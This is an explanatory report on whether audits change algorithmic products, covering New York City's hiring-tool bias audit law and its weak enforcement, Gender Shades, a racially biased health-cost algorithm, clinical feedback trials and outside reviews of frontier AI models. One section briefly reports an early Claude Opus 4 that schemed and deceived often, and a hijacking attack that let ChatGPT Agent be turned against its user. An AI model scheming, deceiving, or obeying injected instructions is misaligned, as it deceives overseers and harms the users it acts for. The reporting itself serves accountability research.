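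For tools that give scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. Employers often use a different cut-off. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the required ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33, but the required ratio is still 1.00.

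### Why a missing report does not prove a violation

Wright and colleagues conducted the first of the two studies about five months after enforcement began. They had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Outsiders cannot see whether an employer uses a covered tool, and the employer makes that judgement itself. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside can establish whether the employer complied. They list seven possible explanations, only some of which would be violations under the city's rule:

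| Why investigators might find nothing | Would this break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no hiring tool of this kind | No |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Not if it is right |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but withholds the results to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
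| It sends notices by post or email | No, but it must still post the audit summary |
| It has posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, because the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

The definition of a covered tool makes the second explanation quite plausible. Suppose two banks use the same model to score applicants. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and gives education and experience 30% each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. The second gives the score and a recruiter's rating 50% each. It relies more on the score than the first bank does, but it needs no audit unless it also uses the score to overrule other conclusions, because the score does not outweigh the recruiter's rating. Someone who applied to both banks could not tell why only one had published a report.

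Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case, which might cost the employer much more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has promised to protect employers from such claims if they publish an audit.

The students found 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have kept them private, stopped using the tool or decided the law did not apply to them, so we can't tell from the published ratios how fair hiring software in New York is in general.

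### What the published audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every bias audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. They could find audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for civil rights, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the analysis.

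At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of ratios were good, because a full audit reports 23 ratios. If 4% of them are low, that is an average of almost one per audit. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

The data behind the ratios were often poor. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records. DCWP requires only an explanation of where the test data came from and why the auditor used them. Some auditors used a random-number function to generate scores for imaginary applicants. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such results may be unrelated to how the tool treats real people.

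Even when an audit uses real records, they may come from other employers. Auditors can pool data from several employers, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely entirely on other companies' data. Gerchick and colleagues thought it likely that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue shared some of the same underlying results. This can be lawful, but readers often could not tell how much of the data in a company's report came from that company. Pooling could hide the effect of a strict cut-off at one employer if others used more lenient ones.

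Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires auditors to count them but leaves these applicants out of the ratios. DCWP does not let auditors guess an applicant's race or sex.

Applicants who do not state their sex can change the result substantially. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 40 of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the ratio would be 1.20.

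Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary numbers. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show that many apparently good results depend on people the auditor could not classify, but neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

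Auditors also disagreed about the formula. Each ratio should divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, so none should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Many auditors had apparently divided by the rate of a group that did not have the highest one, often because they disagreed about which groups to include.

Some auditors and vendors nevertheless made confident claims that amount to audit washing. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. A vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening was free from the influence of any bias.

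Tools were also difficult to track over time. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found a 2024 successor for 13. The other employers may have missed their annual audit, stopped using the tool or moved the report. Some companies replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved a copy lost access to the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcing agency run a public archive and that employers be required to register a valid audit before using a tool. The archive would make reports easier to find, and registration would let the city check them before the tool affects anyone. Neither measure would catch employers who wrongly decide that the law does not cover their tool.

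### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. It asks people who complain to name the tool, describe the job and explain the suspected violation. A candidate who never received a notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used, so the worst violations may be the least likely to produce a complaint.

The State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits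 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. One company may account for several of these, and nobody has ruled on whether any of them broke the law. But the difference suggests that DCWP's review was superficial. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

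The list of 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University, where most of Wright's team was based, and the ACLU. All of them had published something, so the comparison cannot show how many companies broke the law by publishing nothing.

In June 2025, before the Comptroller reported, DCWP's then commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described the department's approach as "education-first".

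The law may have allowed DCWP to investigate employers without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues believed it did not, but the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was permitted and rarely used. The text favours the Comptroller's reading because it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations without requiring a complaint first. However, it gives no explicit power to demand an employer's records.

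DCWP responded that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

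DCWP's refusals matter more than the changes it agreed to make. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller identified. Timko and Schmidt, who report these details, work for DCI Consulting, which sells Local Law 144 audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Even so, their account reflects poorly on how much the city agreed to change.

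### A new commissioner in 2026

The city's approach has since become tougher. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In an autumn speech, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

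New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. Hoodline reports that a City Council bill introduced in May would create an office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement action.

These steps make stricter enforcement more likely, but they are not evidence that more employers now comply. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law, and the Comptroller found that such actions were rare. Published fines or corrected reports would be better evidence that compliance had improved.

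More inspectors could find missing summaries and question employers who claim their tools are not covered. But they could not penalise the bank that gives a score exactly half the weight, or an employer that publishes a very low ratio and changes nothing. DCWP wrote the narrow definition of a covered tool in its own rule, so it could propose a wider one, along with minimum standards for test data and missing information. The City Council would probably have to pass a new law to require employers to act on a bad result.

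## Whether audits change AI products and company decisions

New York's hiring law has produced dozens of published audits, but nobody has shown that it made hiring software fairer. Even if a product improves after an audit, the audit may not be the cause. Suppose an auditor tells the company behind the job-scoring model that its ratio is 0.76, and a year later the ratio is 0.85. The company may have planned to fix the date field anyway. If the ratio for similar, unaudited products rose from 0.75 to 0.81 in the same year, the audit probably accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.09 increase.

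Even an improvement that the audit clearly caused might not help applicants. Banks could keep using the old version, as more than 100 healthcare organisations did with Epic's sepsis model, or they could interview only people with scores so high that the correction makes no difference. To find out whether the correction helped, a researcher would have to compare how many suitable women the banks turned away before and after it.

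Evidence about the effect of audits comes in three grades. The weakest shows that a product or decision changed after an audit. The next shows that it changed more than similar ones that nobody had audited. The strongest shows that fewer people were harmed than would have been without the audit. The Gujarat experiment comes close to the strongest grade, because pollution fell at plants that researchers had chosen at random. But every plant was supposed to be audited, so the experiment compared two ways of arranging audits rather than audits with no audits. The evidence on AI audits is weaker.

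### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The test used more than 1,200 photographs of members of parliament, with far more women and darker-skinned people than the usual test sets. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. The researchers sent all three companies the paper on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

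| Company | Named in 2018 | Error rate for all faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

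IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Each product became more accurate overall, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that naming companies contributed to their improvement. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women in 2018 was close to those of IBM and Megvii before the audit. But without figures for 2017, Raji and Buolamwini could not tell whether Amazon and Kairos had been improving too. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study, so the choice was not random. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, which makes it a poor example of a company under no pressure.

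IBM may have started its improvements before it heard of the audit. In MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* (February 2018), IBM's Ruchir Puri says the company had been working on its new model for eight to nine months. That would put the start in mid-2017, about half a year before IBM received the paper. Puri said the model was not specifically a response to the study, though IBM had used it to address the questions Buolamwini raised. IBM's response was the fastest, but this timing makes it the weakest evidence that the audit had an effect. IBM also had the highest remaining error rate of the three companies.

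Some of the improvement may be limited to this test. The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, but the paper contained enough information to recreate the set, so a company could have tuned its software to it. The error rates also leave out photographs in which a program found no face, so a program could have improved its score by failing to detect difficult faces. The error rate also depends on the confidence threshold. IBM reported 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, compared with 17.0% in the follow-up, because it counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

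Gender classification is also a different task from matching two photographs of the same person, which is what police mostly want software to do. When NIST later tested 189 matching programs, it still found large racial differences in false matches. Nobody has measured whether the new versions reduced harm to the people whose faces they analysed.

Efforts to improve accuracy also raised a problem of consent. To broaden its training data, IBM assembled a set of faces from photographs on the website Flickr. The people who uploaded the photographs had allowed reuse but could not have known that they would be used for facial recognition.

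The companies made their larger decisions in June 2020. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon stopped police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Civil rights groups and politicians had cited the research in letters to companies and regulators, but the announcements followed mass protests against racism, so the audit was at most one cause among several.

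Gender Shades therefore provides good evidence of change, but its evidence of comparison is weak and it has none of reduced harm.

### The health algorithm that predicted costs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. They had the algorithm's inputs, target variable and scores, and the patients' later medical records. This let them look for the cause of the bias as well as measure it, whereas Buolamwini could only submit photographs and record the answers.

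The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a risk score in the top 3% for extra help. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar control. Without this disparity, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those receiving extra help, instead of 17.7%.

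The bias came from the software's target variable, which was how much a patient would cost. The software did not use race as an input, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The software therefore gave many Black patients scores that were too low for their needs, even though it predicted costs well.

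The researchers then trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. In the group with the highest scores, 14.1% of patients were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The change had a drawback for health systems that want to save money, because the patients picked by the health model accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those picked by the cost model.

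After finishing this analysis, the researchers contacted the company that made the software. The company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

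That result comes from an experiment on the company's data. The paper describes putting a better model in the commercial product as a goal for a future version, and does not report that customers received one. By the grades above, the study does not establish even a change in the product on sale, although it does show that a remedy worked well in testing.

The company publicly defended its existing product. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identifies the maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. When the study came out, UnitedHealth said that the model was highly predictive of cost and that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered more in choosing whom to help. New York's financial and health regulators later told UnitedHealth that the results were unlawful in the state, and called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce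 evidence against the study. An Optum spokesperson quoted by Massive Science said that the study "grossly mischaracterized" the tool because one health system had used it incorrectly.

The two sides were partly judging the product by different criteria. It predicted costs as claimed, but failed as a guide to who needed care. An analyst who spoke to Fierce Healthcare questioned whether the tool or the hospital's use of it was at fault. The company's own national analysis partly answers this objection, because it found biased scores well beyond one hospital.

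The defence that doctors make the final choice is weak, because they corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

### What frontier developers changed and refused

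Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test before and after a review, but most frontier developers do not let outsiders do this. So the evidence on whether reviews change these developers' products and decisions consists mainly of accounts that the developers and reviewers chose, or were allowed, to publish.

OpenAI has described one of the clearest cases of an outside test changing a product. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers found two new security weaknesses. Combined with a method of hijacking the model, these could have let an attacker control the systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute retested OpenAI's biological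 safeguards after they were strengthened, which is better evidence than a developer's statement that it has made a repair.

A developer can also accept some advice and reject the rest. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to review how it had tested the danger of malicious retraining. By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It added training data for the attack it was simulating, replaced an outdated test on viruses and explained its assumptions more clearly. These changes improved the evidence behind the decision to release the model, but the review may not have changed the decision itself.

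In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice in May, when it released a later version of the model. It said that it had seen similar problems in its own tests and had largely corrected them with further training. The early version never reached customers, which was consistent with the advice. But the review may have changed little, because companies rarely sell unfinished models and Anthropic already knew about the problem.

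METR's 2026 reviews mostly affected what outsiders could see. For example, OpenAI supplied more records of the Hugging Face attack. No published record shows that a reviewer in any of these cases made a company delay or cancel a release it had decided on.

This evidence shows at most that products or decisions changed. As Brundage and colleagues note, readers usually cannot tell whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. Rejected advice is therefore probably under-reported, and so are some repairs, since a company may not want to reveal that a fault existed. It is also hard to find a comparison group, because there are few frontier developers and most have had some kind of outside review.

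### How often audits lead to accountability

Well-known cases give a poor idea of how often audits succeed, because people are more likely to write about an audit that changed something. In a 2024 survey, Birhane and colleagues considered academic studies as well as audits by journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and linked the differences to the audits' design, methods and institutional backing.

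The survey supports the view that exposing a fault is often not enough to bring about change. It offers evidence of change across many cases but has no comparison group. It does not provide a success rate, because an audit can have effects years later or in private, and a company can make a change after an audit for unrelated reasons.

One possible reason for the failures is that auditors plan the investigation more carefully than the follow-up. Kun discusses a study of 435 auditing tools that divides an audit into seven stages, from discovering harms to publicising the results and campaigning on them. None of the stages covers correcting the AI system.

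### Trials of feedback to clinicians

Medicine has much stronger evidence about a different kind of audit. Someone measures a clinician's work, such as the share of patients who receive a recommended drug, compares it with a standard and tells the clinician the result. The 2026 version of *Audit and feedback*, a review by Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, covers 292 randomised trials. Its main analysis uses 177 trials that compared clinicians who received such feedback with clinicians who did not.

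In the median result, the share of cases in which clinicians followed the standard rose by 2.7 percentage points more with feedback than without it. The average, with larger trials given more weight, was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If clinicians had been following a recommendation for 60 of every 100 patients, feedback would typically raise this to about 63, or to 66 by the weighted average. Feedback brought no improvement in at least a quarter of the results.

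The effects were larger when clinicians had been performing poorly, when the figures described one person's work instead of a team's, and when the comparison was with top performers or a benchmark. They were also larger when a respected colleague was involved and when the feedback came with a plan for improvement. Unexpectedly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. These patterns mostly come from comparing different trials, so trials that used an action plan may have differed in other ways. Many clinicians received training along with the feedback, which may account for part of the gain.

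Researchers assigned clinicians at random in these trials, which provides a comparison that most AI studies lack. But the trials measured clinicians' practice, and better practice does not necessarily make patients healthier. The trials are also only indirect evidence about AI audits. A doctor who learns that she prescribes too many antibiotics can prescribe fewer the next day, and usually accepts the standard. A company has to pay engineers to change a product, may lose sales or time, and may dispute the criterion, as Optum did. Most of the trials did not involve an outside auditor publishing a company's failures, or a regulator deciding whether to punish it. The effect on companies could be larger or smaller than 6.2 points, and nobody can estimate it from these trials.

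The trials give a reason to be cautious about simple reporting. Telling health professionals how they had performed typically changed only a few decisions in a hundred, even though they have a direct duty to their patients.

### When change followed

Four conditions might explain why some audits lead to change: publicity, a named target, a specific remedy and a body that can impose a penalty.

| Case | Publicity and naming | Specific remedy | Body able to impose a penalty | What followed |
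|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Wide publicity, three rivals named | A measurable fault, but no detailed instructions | None directly involved | New versions with fewer errors |
| Health cost algorithm | Wide publicity, but only the press and regulators named the maker | Predict health as well as cost | New York's regulators | A fix that worked in testing |
| Tests of ChatGPT Agent | Private until after the repair | Close two weaknesses | None directly involved | A repair within one business day |
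| Review of gpt-oss-120b | Private until the release | 22 recommendations | None directly involved | OpenAI acted on half of them |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | Private until the release of a later version | Do not deploy this version | None directly involved | More training, then release |
| New York hiring audits | Employers must publish results | None required | The city, but not for a bad result | No demonstrated improvement |

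There are too few cases to measure how much each condition matters, and several conditions often occur together. But the cases in the table show that publicity is neither necessary nor sufficient for an audit to lead to change. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent before the public knew of the weaknesses, while New York employers can publish a low ratio without changing their practices.

Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once puts pressure on each, because none wants to be the only one that has not improved. They also recommend warning companies privately first, as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. The company then has time to prepare a fix but knows that publication is coming. Both ideas fit the Gender Shades results, although the study did not test them separately.

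Audits probably also lead to more change when they suggest a specific remedy. OpenAI's engineers knew exactly which weaknesses to fix, and effects in the clinical trials were larger when feedback came with a plan. The health researchers could suggest a new target variable because they had access to the old one. But faults with an obvious remedy are often the easiest to fix, so suggesting a remedy may seem to help more than it does.

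Whether audits need the threat of a penalty to work is more contentious. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction. Yet Microsoft, IBM and Megvii improved their products without an order from a regulator. They may have feared losing customers, which can work as an informal penalty. Kun gives the example of networking equipment makers, which submit their products for compatibility testing because nobody wants to buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices. This pressure is strongest when the fault harms the buyer. A company that buys face-analysis software wants accurate results, but a bank may not notice that its hiring model rejects good applicants, and the applicants cannot choose another model. A regulator's penalty therefore matters more for faults in hiring software than for faults that customers can see.

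How much a change costs the company may matter as much as any of these conditions. Correcting the errors for darker-skinned women made the face-analysis products better overall, and the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent threatened OpenAI's own customers. Asking a company to postpone a valuable release, or to stop selling to a group of customers, is asking for a much more expensive change. Companies had other reasons to want the best-documented changes, so those changes are weak evidence of how a company would respond to expensive advice.

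Researchers could run better studies of ordinary products. They could test ten hiring models, give every company its own results, publish the results of five chosen at random, and test all ten again a year later on new applications. This would separate the effect of publicity from the effect of a private warning, though with so few companies it would detect only a large difference. The researchers could also ask the companies' customers which version of the model they were using and whom they interviewed. There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment. Instead, a reviewer could record each recommendation, the developer's answer and the date before a release, then publish the full list afterwards, including the recommendations the developer refused.
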